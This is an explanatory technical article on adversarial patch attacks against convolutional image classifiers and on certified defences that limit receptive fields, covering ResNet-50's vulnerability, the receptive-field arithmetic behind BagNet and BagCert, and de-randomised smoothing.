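# Restricting the receptive field of convolutional networks as a defence against local adversarial perturbations

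## How a small patch can control a convolutional network

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "banana" or "stop sign". For most of the past decade, the usual design has been the convolutional neural network, in which each value in a layer depends on a small neighbourhood of the layer before. An attacker who changes only a small region of the picture, for instance by sticking a printed square on a table or a road sign, can often make such a network return a wrong label, sometimes one the attacker chose. Researchers call the altered region an adversarial patch and the change a local perturbation.

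Small-receptive-field defences change the network itself. An output's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. These defences keep the receptive field of each internal output small, so that a patch reaches only a few outputs, and combine the outputs by a rule that prevents a few corrupted ones from changing the prediction.

### The first patch attacks

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana and a notebook on a table. VGG16, a standard classifier at the time, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a small printed sticker on the table, the same network returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had optimised the sticker's pixels in advance to work on almost any photograph, rather than for that scene, so one attacker could publish such a sticker for others to print.

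To describe the optimisation, let $A(p, x, l, t)$ be the image that results from pasting the patch $p$ into the image $x$ at the place $l$, after a transformation $t$ such as a rotation or a change of scale. Brown and colleagues searched for the patch that maximises the expected log-probability of a target class $\hat y$:

$$\hat p = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\,\big[\log \Pr(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

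The expectation is over training images, transformations and locations, and gradient descent adjusts the patch's pixels. Because the background keeps changing during training, the patch cannot depend on any particular background. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, did much worse in tests, so resemblance to a toaster does not explain the effect.

According to Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, a patch this general had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions. Their own attack, Localized and Visible Adversarial Noise, used a smaller patch that was not designed to be printed. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, describes the two attacks as concurrent work, one physical and one digital. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000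 classes. They placed a 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of a 299-by-299-pixel image, where it covered 2% of the image and usually none of the main object.

Karmon and colleagues first trained each patch for a single image and a single position, and let its pixel values go beyond the range of a real picture. The network assigned at least 90% confidence to the target class in 75% or 79% of trials (the paper gives both figures), and returned a wrong label in 98%. Shifting one of these patches by one pixel restored the original label, so the group trained a second kind on 100 images and random positions. With pixel values kept in the normal range and the patch in the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images, the network ranked the target class first in 74.1% of attempts. Success varied widely with the target, from "baseball", which worked on nearly every kind of picture, to "volcano", which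 worked on few. Based on only 14 targets, the group suggests that a class with a distinctive local texture is easier to imitate in a small square than one that depends on overall shape.

An attacker can use a ready-made patch instead of optimising a new one. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, took patches from a public collection and pasted them on a fine grid of positions across the ImageNet validation images. One patch, designed to produce the label "plate", was 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image (5% of the area). Placed at random, it changed the label that ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, gave to 39% of the images it had classified correctly. For 84% of the images, at least one position changed the label. When the patch was shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels, which is 0.2% of the image (the paper's text gives 2%), there was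 still such a position in 69% of them. These figures count any wrong label, so they measure how often a patch causes an error, not how often an attacker can control the output. A search over thousands of positions will also pick up many images that the network had classified by a narrow margin.

### What the attacker may do

A defence can promise something only against a stated attacker, and the stated limits are its threat model. Work on provable patch defences has largely settled on one, which Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, write as follows. Take an image $x$ with all values between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be a mask that equals 1 on one contiguous block of pixels and 0 everywhere else, and let $x''$ be any image whatsoever. The attacker may submit

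$$x' = (1 - p) \odot x + p \odot x''$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the block the image stays as it was, and inside it the attacker's content replaces the original. The block may lie anywhere, including on top of the object. The defender knows an upper bound on its size, but neither its place nor its content. Any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker, which is an easier goal than a chosen label and so a harder case to defend.

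The attacker is also assumed to know the architecture, the weights and the defence, which is called white-box access. This gives the attacker less of an advantage than it may seem, because patches can also be found without it. Brown and colleagues trained patches on four networks and tested them, with some success, on a fifth that was not used in training. PatchAttack, a later method described in *PatchCleanser*, uses reinforcement learning to find patches without access to the network's internals.

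Most experiments use square patches. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out that a guarantee against a square also covers every shape that fits inside it, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. The usual patch sizes have changed little since then. The experiments in *CertMask* (2025) use squares covering 1, 2 and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, and 0.4% and 2.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. On a 224-by-224 image, a 3% square is about 39 pixels wide.

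Most research on adversarial examples concerns a different attacker, who may change every pixel but only slightly, so that $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ too small for a person to notice. The patch attacker may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Chiang and colleagues argue that the whole-image version is a poor model of physical attacks, because someone with stickers or paint can change only part of what the camera records. A defence against one attacker does not reliably protect against the other. In tests by Kimhi and colleagues, a ResNet-50 given adversarial training (training on attacked images) lost 36% of its correct labels to the randomly placed 5% "plate" patch, compared with 39% for the ordinary network. With a patch a quarter of that area, the training helped more, reducing the loss from 19% to 11%. Conversely, a guarantee against patches does not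 cover small changes over the whole image.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolution slides a small window across its input. At each position, it multiplies the values in the window by a fixed grid of weights, called the kernel, and adds up the products. The kernel size is the width of the window, and the stride is the distance the window moves at each step. The sums, arranged by window position, form a feature map. With a stride of 2, the map is half as wide as the input. A layer applies many kernels, so each position in its output holds a vector of numbers, called the feature vector.

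Receptive fields grow with depth. A value after one 3-by-3 convolution depends on a square of input pixels 3 wide. The square is 5 wide after two convolutions and 7 wide after three, which is the example *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) uses. A layer with kernel size $k$ increases the width by $k-1$ times the product of all the strides before it. If the first of the three layers has a stride of 2, the field is $3 + 4 + 4 = 11$ pixels wide instead of 7. Fields soon reach widths of hundreds of pixels in a deep network with several such strides.

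At the end, the network has to turn a map into one answer. ResNet-50 reduces a 224-by-224 photograph to a 7-by-7 map, which makes 49 positions with a feature vector at each. Average pooling replaces the 49 vectors by their mean. A final linear layer then computes one score per class from that mean, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Write $f_i$ for the vector at position $i$, $n$ for the number of positions, and $w_c$ and $b_c$ for the weights and the constant that the linear layer holds for class $c$. Then

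$$w_c^\top \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} f_i\Big) + b_c \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\big(w_c^\top f_i + b_c\big)$$

The left side averages first and then applies the linear layer, which is the usual order. The right side applies the linear layer at each position separately and then averages the results. The two sides are equal because averaging commutes with a linear layer. The bracket on the right is the local output at position $i$, which is the set of class scores that this position would give if it were the only one. Writing the network this way doesn't change it, but makes it possible to see which of the 49 local outputs a patch has altered and by how much, and to replace the mean with another rule. Xiang and colleagues build their defence on the right-hand form.

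### Why removing the patch first did not work

The early defences tried to erase the patch from the image before it reached the network, which they left unchanged. Digital Watermarking, which Jamie Hayes published in 2018, measures how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel, looks for a dense cluster of high values and blanks it out. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), by Naseer, Khan and Porikli, uses the fact that neighbouring pixels inside a patch tend to differ sharply. It multiplies every pixel by $1 - \lambda g(x)$, where $g$ measures the local contrast and $\lambda$ sets the strength, so that high-contrast regions fade. Both defences had encouraging results. Hayes, for example, reported 63% accuracy on 400 ImageNet images under patches that covered 2% of the pixels.

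Chiang and colleagues first roughly reproduced these results, then tested attacks that took the defence into account. A network with gradient smoothing was 78% accurate under 42-by-42 patches when the attack ignored the defence. When the attacker also optimised the patch through the smoothing step, accuracy fell to 14%, and to 3% with 60-by-60 patches. With Digital Watermarking, accuracy under the smaller patches fell from 56% to 13%. Its blanking step has no useful derivative, so Chiang and colleagues ran it normally in the forward direction but computed gradients as if it left the image unchanged. In all these tests the attacker could only use the corners of the image, which is a weaker threat model than the one above.

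Gradient smoothing failed because it relies on patches having sharp contrast, which an attacker can train a patch to avoid. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and reports the same collapse on ResNet-50, where accuracy under attack was 0.3% without a defence and 1.0% with smoothing. Digital Watermarking raised accuracy under attack to about 32%, but it cut accuracy on unattacked images from 76.1% to 42.4%. Each patch in these tests had to work on all images, which may be why accuracy under attack stayed higher than in the tests of Chiang and colleagues.

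Results like these led to a distinction between empirical and certified defences. The aim is to measure the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every patch the threat model allows. Researchers can test only some of these patches, so the accuracy they find is an upper bound on that share, and a better attack can only lower it. A certified defence includes a procedure that can prove, for a given image, that no allowed patch changes the correct prediction. The share of test images with such a proof, called the certified accuracy, is a lower bound that holds even against attacks not yet invented, provided they stay within the threat model. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images classified correctly, is used to measure how much the defence reduces accuracy when no attacker is present.

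Empirical defences have improved since 2018 but remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested eleven defences, nine of them empirical, under one protocol for networks that locate people in images. They conclude that adaptive attacks can still bypass existing defences to a substantial degree, although some defences hold up better than others. They also point out that certification requires the defender to fix the size and number of patches in advance.

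Chiang and colleagues then built the first certified defence against patches. For a given position, they let every pixel under the patch take any value from 0 to 1, then compute, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each value in the network. If the lowest possible score of the true class is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no patch at that position can succeed. The procedure must be repeated for every position, or 784 times for a 5-by-5 patch on a 32-by-32 image. The intervals also widen with each layer, which, as Yu and colleagues note, makes the method hard to apply to networks as deep as ResNet. Xiang and colleagues judged both its clean and its certified accuracy to be poor. A proof for large images needed a tighter limit on a patch's effect inside the network, and finding one required a closer study of that effect.

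### ResNet-50 under attack

Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and examined each of its local outputs. They used 5,000 ImageNet validation images and the full validation sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The patch covered 3% of the pixels. For each image, they tried five random positions, optimised the patch for 500 steps at each, and kept the best result. An attacker could try every position, so the figures, if anything, understate the danger.

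| | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong local predictions, clean image | 59.9% | 15.3% | 27.0% |
| Wrong local predictions, with patch | 84.4% | 56.4% | 67.0% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 24.5 | 41.1 | 40.0 |
| Wrong final predictions, with patch | 99.9% | 99.1% | 95.5% |

A patch covering 3% of the image corrupted between a quarter and two fifths of all local predictions. It can affect so many because of the network's large receptive field, which is 483 by 483 pixels in ResNet-50. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so even an output in the corner of the output map has a receptive field that covers the entire image. A patch anywhere in the image is therefore in the receptive field of all 49 outputs.

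The patch's reach explains only part of the result in the last row. On ImageNette, 43.6% of the local predictions were still correct under attack, yet the final prediction was correct for fewer than 1% of the images. If the incorrect local predictions had counted no more than the others, the correct class would have won far more often. The rest of the damage comes from averaging the local scores, because a few extreme values can dominate a mean. Xiang and colleagues plotted the largest local scores on attacked images and found that the patch produced extremely high scores for the wrong class.

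A patch can change the prediction by controlling only a few positions. Suppose each of the 49 positions gives the correct class a score of 6 and one wrong class a score of 2. The means are 6 and 2, so the prediction is correct. If a patch controls four positions and sets the correct class to 0 and the wrong class to 60 at each, the correct class has a mean of $(45 \times 6 + 4 \times 0)/49 \approx 5.5$ and the wrong class a mean of $(45 \times 2 + 4 \times 60)/49 \approx 6.7$. The wrong class wins although 45 of the 49 positions still score the correct class higher. A single position would be enough if the patch could set the correct class to 0 there and raise the wrong class above 192.

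A defence has to remove both causes. If every output depends on the patch, no way of combining them is safe, since the attacker may be able to alter them all. If only four depend on it but the network averages all the outputs, those four can still decide the result. Ordinary networks use the mean because it gathers weak evidence from many positions and lets a few confident ones outweigh many uncertain ones. On clean ImageNet images, 59.9% of the local predictions are wrong, yet the network as a whole labels about 76% of images correctly, according to Yu and colleagues. A patch exploits the influence that averaging gives to a few confident positions, and any safer rule has to give up some of that influence.

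### How far the influence of a patch really extends

In the case study, most of the local predictions that were correct on clean ImageNette images stayed correct under attack, even though the patch lay in all 49 receptive fields. This is because pixels within a receptive field differ greatly in influence. With three successive one-dimensional convolutions of kernel size 3, for example, the output depends on seven input pixels, which have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to it. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 49 paths and a corner pixel has one.

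Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as layers accumulate. They measure the influence of a pixel by the partial derivative of the output with respect to it, and call the region where this is more than negligible the effective receptive field. For $n$ layers with stride 1, kernel size $k$, equal weights and no nonlinear steps, the influence along one axis approaches a Gaussian curve with standard deviation

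$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

With $n$ layers and kernels $k$ pixels wide, the theoretical field is $n(k-1)+1$ pixels wide. For 20 layers and $k=3$, that is 41 pixels, but the standard deviation of the influence is only about 3.7 pixels, so nearly all of it comes from a central band some 15 pixels wide. The effective field grows with the square root of the depth, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to the depth, so the gap widens as networks get deeper. The proof covers only simplified networks, but simulations with random weights and the usual nonlinear steps gave an influence distribution of nearly the same shape. In a trained network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels, Luo and colleagues measured an effective diameter of about 150 pixels.

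For ResNet-50, Yu and colleagues measured an effective radius of 71 pixels. A disc of that radius covers about a third of a 224-by-224 image, which roughly matches the share of local predictions that the patch spoiled.

From this concentration Yu and colleagues derive the extreme values that Xiang and colleagues observed. Let $\tilde f_i$ be the feature vector at position $i$ on the clean image and $f^*_i$ the change that the patch causes there. To succeed, the changes, summed over all positions, must outweigh the clean evidence, summed over all positions. Suppose the weight vectors of the two competing classes have equal length and stand at right angles. Then a change of length $\|f^*_i\|$ can shift the difference between their scores by at most $\sqrt 2\,\|f^*_i\|$, in units of that common length. If the clean features point squarely at the correct class, success requires

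$$\sqrt{2}\,\sum_i \|f^*_i\| \;>\; \sum_i \|\tilde f_i\|$$

On average, then, the change must be at least 0.7 times as long as a clean feature vector. But the patch has appreciable influence on only some positions, so the change near the patch must be much longer than the average over the map. With the measured radius of 71, the largest change must be at least 2.2 times the mean clean length. This is an estimate, not a proven bound, because the assumptions are idealised and real features are less closely aligned with their class. It held for 99.2% of the images tested, with patches covering 5% of the area. In the sampled layers, the ratio rose with depth, from 1.05 in an early block to 3.39 in the last one.

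These measurements bear on an earlier disagreement about why patches work. Brown and colleagues supposed that a patch is far more salient to the network than any real object. Karmon and colleagues doubted this, because the patch often did not stand out when they used gradients to find which pixels to change to restore the correct label. Both findings can be right, because a gradient measures the effect of a further small change, whereas the length of a feature vector measures how strongly the network is already responding. The patch stands out clearly when measured by feature-vector length, and Yu and colleagues later built a defence that clips overlong feature vectors.

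Ordinary networks already have a fairly small effective receptive field, but this cannot be used to prove robustness to a patch, because pixels outside the field can still affect the output. In their simulations, Luo and colleagues count a pixel as inside the field if its influence exceeds about 4.5% of the central pixel's. Pixels outside have less influence individually, but a patch can combine the effects of many. A 39-by-39 patch contains 1,521 pixels. If each has 1% of the central pixel's influence, and the attacker chooses every value so that the effects point the same way, their combined influence is about that of 15 central pixels.

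The derivative also measures the effect of small changes, averaged over inputs, whereas an attacker makes large changes to one input and chooses the most damaging ones. The effective field depends on training as well as architecture. In the street-scene network, its diameter was about 100 pixels before training and 150 afterwards. A defence that relied on the effective field would repeat the mistake of the early defences, which relied on a property that patches usually had. By contrast, a pixel outside an output's theoretical receptive field has no path to that output, whatever the weights or the patch. The kernel sizes and strides alone determine how many local outputs a patch can reach. In ResNet-50, a patch can reach all 49. Reducing that number requires a network with smaller theoretical fields, such as BagNet, which replaces most of the larger kernels with kernels of size 1.

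## Replacing large kernels with small ones

The number of local outputs a patch can affect depends on how much each layer widens the receptive field. A short sum over kernel sizes and strides gives this number and shows which kernels are worth replacing.

### How kernels and strides add up

Number the layers from the input upwards, and write $k_l$ and $s_l$ for the kernel size and stride of layer $l$. A value in the last layer then has a receptive field of width

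$$r = 1 + \sum_{l} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i$$

The product of the earlier strides, called the cumulative stride, is the distance in pixels of the original image between neighbouring values in the input to layer $l$. A layer with a kernel of size 1 adds nothing to the receptive field, since $k_l - 1 = 0$. Pooling layers count in the same way as convolutions. In residual networks such as ResNet, where shortcuts bypass some layers, the path with the largest receptive field determines that of the network. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) and *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) explain these calculations in detail.

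In ResNet-50 the sum grows quickly. The first layer has a kernel of size 7 and adds 6 pixels, and a pooling layer adds 4. Sixteen 3-by-3 convolutions follow: three at a cumulative stride of 4, four at 8, six at 16 and three at 32. Together they give

$$1 + 6 + 4 + 24 + 64 + 192 + 192 = 483,$$

which is the width listed in the *receptive field* library by Araujo, Norris and Sim. The last nine 3-by-3 layers account for 384 of the 483 pixels, because by then one step on the feature map corresponds to 16 or 32 pixels of the image. With kernels of size 1 in those nine layers, the field would be only 99 pixels wide.

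Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, use the choice of kernels to set the receptive field of BagCert, their certified patch defence. Their ImageNet network has one initial convolution and eight residual blocks, which are groups of layers bridged by a shortcut. Each block has a kernel size of either 1 or 3. Blocks 1 and 3 have a stride of 2, and everything else has a stride of 1. The version with the smallest field adds up like this:

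| Layer | Kernel size | Cumulative stride on entry | Pixels added | Field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Block 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Blocks 6 to 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 |

The four 3-by-3 layers give a receptive field $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 17$ pixels wide. A 3-by-3 kernel in block 7 adds 8 more pixels, because the cumulative stride there is also 4, and widens the field to 25. Another 3-by-3 kernel in block 2 adds only 4, bringing the width to 29 pixels, the largest in the ImageNet experiments.

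Each stride above 1 therefore increases the number of pixels that every later 3-by-3 kernel adds to the receptive field. The BagCert networks for CIFAR-10 have a stride of 1 throughout, so each 3-by-3 layer adds 2 pixels. Two such layers give a receptive field of 5 pixels, and six give 13.

### BagNet and its original purpose

The networks in patch defences descend from BagNet, introduced in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019). Brendel and Bethge built it as a classifier whose decisions people could trace, not as a defence. In an ordinary deep network, the effect of one part of the image depends on what the other parts contain, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed to the result.

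Brendel and Bethge based BagNet on bag-of-features models, which were among the most successful methods of object recognition before deep learning. Such a model has a vocabulary of typical image fragments, called visual words. It counts how often each one occurs in a picture, ignoring where, and classifies the picture from the counts. If the classifier is linear, each occurrence adds a fixed amount to the score of each class. BagNet keeps this addition but replaces the explicit vocabulary with local features that a deep network learns.

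That network is a ResNet-50 with most of the 3-by-3 convolutions replaced by 1-by-1 ones and a few changes to the strides. Its three versions, BagNet-9, BagNet-17 and BagNet-33, are named after the width of their receptive fields in pixels. The widths fit a design with 3-by-3 layers at cumulative strides of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The first three layers give a field of $1 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 9$ pixels, the fourth widens it to 17 and the fifth to 33.

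Like ResNet-50, BagNet computes a vector of 2,048 features at each position and averages the local outputs. But in BagNet-17, each local output classifies one 17-by-17 square using only the pixels inside it. According to the documentation of *bag of local features models*, Brendel and Bethge's code repository, this is equivalent to splitting the image into separate pieces, although the network processes the whole image in one pass.

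The local scores for a class, arranged by position, form a map of the evidence for that class. Brendel and Bethge used these maps to explain the network's mistakes. In ImageNet's pictures of tench, a large fish, people tend to hold up their catch, and the network often recognised the class by fingers against a greenish background. It labelled a picture of a cleaver "granny smith" because pieces of green cucumber in the picture had edges like an apple's.

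The classifier and the mean are both linear, so when two changes to an image are more than one field width apart, their joint effect on a score is exactly the sum of their individual effects. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would therefore provide more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

They also tested how far ordinary networks depart from this rule. They blanked out squares of an image one at a time, added up the effects, and compared the total with the effect of blanking out all the squares together. In VGG-16, squares more than about 30 pixels apart interacted little, while deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. If ordinary networks already rely heavily on local evidence, BagNet-17's performance is less surprising: it matches the landmark 2012 network AlexNet at placing the true class among its top five predictions.

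BagNet's smaller strides increase its computing time. Its total stride is 8, compared with 32 for ResNet-50, so on a 224-pixel image BagNet-17 has 676 output positions instead of 49. Brendel and Bethge measured about 155 images per second for BagNet and 570 for ResNet-50, and attribute the gap to the finer feature maps. But Xiang and colleagues found almost no difference on ImageNette, with 12.1 milliseconds per image for BagNet-17 and 11.8 for ResNet-50. The discrepancy may be because Brendel and Bethge processed 64 images at a time, which uses a graphics processor more fully than processing single images.

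### What a 1-by-1 layer still computes

A 1-by-1 convolution computes each output from a single input position, which holds a vector with one value per channel. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix and usually applies a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero. A stack of 1-by-1 layers is therefore a small fully connected network applied at every position with the same weights.

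Such a stack can recognise combinations of features within the region. If earlier layers have encoded a dark curve in one channel and an orange surface in another, a 1-by-1 layer can output a high value only where both occur. A 1-by-1 layer can also use the arrangement of pixels within the region if the 3-by-3 layers have encoded it in the channels. Adding more 1-by-1 layers does not let the stack use pixels outside the region.

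Extra depth remains useful because the nonlinear steps between 1-by-1 layers let the network compute a more complicated function of the same few pixels with each added layer. Without those steps, the stack would reduce to a single matrix. In an ordinary network, added depth usually widens the receptive field, but here the designer can choose the two separately. All five CIFAR-10 versions of BagCert have eight residual blocks, whether the field is 5 or 13 pixels wide.

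The number of parameters can also stay high, because a designer can add channels to make up for the smaller kernels. Reducing the kernel size from 3 to 1 removes eight ninths of a layer's weights. In a layer with 768 input and 768 output channels, the width that Metzen and Yatsura use for CIFAR-10, this reduces the number of weights from 5.3 million to about 590,000. One of their CIFAR-10 networks still has 47 million parameters, about four times as many as the common ResNet-18.

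BagCert represents a 7-by-7 square of a colour image, which consists of 147 numbers, as a vector of 768 numbers. BagNet-17 represents a 17-by-17 square, which consists of 867 numbers, as a vector of 2,048. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main limit on these networks. The more serious limit is that squares this small often do not contain enough of the object to identify it.

### From BagNet to BagCert

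Three defences from 2020 and 2021 used small receptive fields to protect against adversarial patches. Xiang and colleagues kept BagNet and changed how its local outputs combine. Clipped BagNet did the same, limiting the size of the local scores. Metzen and Yatsura built a similar network of their own and trained it for certification from the start.

Like BagNet, BagCert replaces most 3-by-3 kernels of a ResNet with 1-by-1 kernels. It also uses a stride of 1 in nearly all layers, which limits how much the later 3-by-3 kernels enlarge the receptive field. The small stride also gives a detailed output map, with 56 by 56 local outputs on ImageNet and 32 by 32 on CIFAR-10, one for each CIFAR-10 pixel.

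BagCert has no dense layers and ends instead with a 1-by-1 convolution that has one output per class. A dense layer connects every input value to every output value, so one that took in the whole feature map would extend the receptive field to the entire image. BagCert also omits BagNet's final average pooling, so the network returns a full map of local class scores. A separate step turns these scores into zeros and ones and adds them up.

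The receptive-field formula is valid only if no other operation mixes information between positions. If a layer rescaled each feature map by its mean over the current image, for example, a patch could influence every position through that mean. BagCert uses batch normalisation, which in its standard form avoids this problem at inference by rescaling with averages stored during training. A transformer normally lets every position exchange information with every other, but *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts this exchange to obtain a transformer with a small receptive field.

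Metzen and Yatsura count a local output as within a patch's reach if the patch could change it for some image, some patch content and some setting of the weights. Training therefore cannot enlarge the set of such outputs.

### How many outputs a patch can reach

The next step is to count these outputs. Along one axis, let neighbouring receptive fields start $s$ pixels apart, so that output $j$ depends on the pixels from $js$ to $js + r - 1$. Let the patch cover the pixels from $a$ to $a + p - 1$. The two stretches overlap exactly when

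$$a - r + 1 \;\le\; js \;\le\; a + p - 1$$

This range contains $p + r - 1$ whole numbers. At most one in every $s$ consecutive numbers is a multiple of $s$, so the patch can reach at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

outputs along the axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a square patch, the affected outputs lie in a block of $w$ by $w$ positions, the corrupted window.

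Xiang and colleagues derive the same formula by finding the widest patch that can touch at most $n$ receptive fields. That patch is $ns - r + 1$ pixels wide, and solving for $n$ gives the formula. In their example, the fields are 3 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart. A patch 6 pixels wide touches at most two of them, but a patch 7 pixels wide can touch three.

The table applies the formula to a 32-by-32 patch, which covers 2% of a 224-by-224 image. Xiang and colleagues report a 26-by-26 output map for BagNet-17. This matches a network without padding, whose output map has $\lfloor (224 - r)/s \rfloor + 1$ positions per side. The same rule gives the map sizes for BagNet-9 and BagNet-33.

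| Network | Field $r$ | Stride $s$ | Output map | Corrupted window | Reachable outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27 × 27 | 5 × 5 | 25 of 729 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26 × 26 | 6 × 6 | 36 of 676 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24 × 24 | 8 × 8 | 64 of 576 | 11.1% |
| BagCert, smallest field | 17 | 4 | 56 × 56 | 12 × 12 | 144 of 3,136 | 4.6% |
| BagCert, largest field | 29 | 4 | 56 × 56 | 15 × 15 | 225 of 3,136 | 7.2% |
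| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7 × 7 | whole map | 49 of 49 | 100% |

For ResNet-50, the formula gives a window 17 positions wide, more than twice the width of the map. In BagNet-17, at least 640 of the 676 outputs are identical to those for the clean image, whatever the patch contains.

The stride has little effect on the share, because a smaller stride increases the number of reachable outputs and the total number of outputs by about the same factor. The share is roughly $\big((p + r - 1)/n\big)^2$ for an image $n$ pixels wide. BagNet-17 and the smallest BagCert network differ in the table only because BagNet has fewer positions near the border. As Metzen and Yatsura note, the ratio of input to output resolution mostly affects the amount of computation. The share cannot fall much below the 2% of the image that the patch covers, because even with a field one pixel wide, the patch would affect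 the outputs under it.

On small images, the same field width exposes a larger share of the outputs. For BagCert on CIFAR-10, with a stride of 1 and a 5-by-5 patch, the window is simply $r + 4$ positions wide:

| Field $r$ | Corrupted window | Reachable outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 × 9 | 81 of 1,024 | 7.9% |
| 7 | 11 × 11 | 121 of 1,024 | 11.8% |
| 9 | 13 × 13 | 169 of 1,024 | 16.5% |
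| 11 | 15 × 15 | 225 of 1,024 | 22.0% |
| 13 | 17 × 17 | 289 of 1,024 | 28.2% |

The patch covers 2.4% of the image in every row. With a receptive field of 13 pixels, the patch affects more than a quarter of the outputs, so the rest must favour the correct class more clearly.

Xiang and colleagues found that BagNet performs poorly on images this small, so they enlarged them to 192 by 192 pixels. This makes the patch 30 pixels wide, and for BagNet-17 it reaches 36 of 484 outputs, or 7.4%. They used bicubic interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, so a patch on the original image also alters a border around those 30 pixels. A strict guarantee for the original image would have to include this border in $p$.

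The number of outputs a patch can reach depends on its shape as well as its area. For a rectangle, the formula applies to each side separately. With a field of 7 pixels and a stride of 1, a strip of 24 by 1 pixels can reach $30 \times 7 = 210$ outputs, while a 5-by-5 square, one pixel larger in area, reaches 121. A defender who limits only the area of the patch therefore has to allow for long, thin shapes, which Metzen and Yatsura include in their tests.

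### Why BagNet alone gives no guarantee

A small receptive field limits how many outputs a patch can change, but not by how much. BagNet still takes a plain average of its local scores, which a few extreme scores can dominate, as they do in ResNet-50. If the correct class leads a rival by 2 points on average at the 640 outputs of BagNet-17 that the patch cannot reach, the patch can reverse the prediction by giving the rival an average lead of more than $640 \times 2/36 \approx 35.6$ points at the other 36. Pixel values have fixed limits, so the local scores must have a maximum too, but nothing in BagNet's ordinary training keeps that maximum low.

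The additivity that makes BagNet easy to interpret also helps the attacker. A 32-pixel patch away from the image border covers the entire receptive fields of at least four BagNet-17 outputs. The scores of these outputs depend only on the patch, so they add the same amount of false evidence in every picture.

Xiang and colleagues state that BagNet by itself has no provable robustness, and one of their experiments comes close to testing this. They ran BagNet-17 on ImageNette with negative scores set to zero and the masking step of their defence switched off. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, and certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the pixels was 0%. Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so an attack would not necessarily succeed on every image. Proving robustness requires a limit on the total contribution of the 36 outputs that a patch can affect, and a plain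 average does not provide one.

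## Classifying pieces of the image separately

BagNet divides the image into small squares implicitly, through the sizes of its kernels. A defender can also do this explicitly by blanking out everything except one piece of the image, giving the result to an ordinary classifier such as ResNet-50, and repeating with other pieces. Xiang and colleagues describe this as the other general way to build a network with a small receptive field. Each prediction is a local output whose receptive field is only the visible piece, however large the classifier's own receptive field is, because the classifier receives no other part of the image.

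Classifying pieces separately allows some design choices that small kernels rule out. The piece can be a long strip, a shape that a stack of square kernels does not produce, and the classifier can have any architecture. If the piece stays at its original place in the frame, the classifier can also learn to use its position. This takes more computation, because the classifier has to run once per piece instead of once per image.

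### Blocks and columns

The main defence of this kind is de-randomised smoothing. Levine and Feizi (2020) presented it in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, adapting their earlier defence against an attacker who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. The earlier defence kept a few randomly chosen pixels, blanked out ("ablated") the rest, classified what was left, and took a vote over many such selections.

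An attacker can influence one of these votes only if at least one of the kept pixels lies under the attack. For $k$ kept pixels and an $m$-by-$m$ patch on an image of $h$ by $w$ pixels, the probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{hw - m^2}{k}\Big/\binom{hw}{k} \;\approx\; \frac{k\,m^2}{hw}$$

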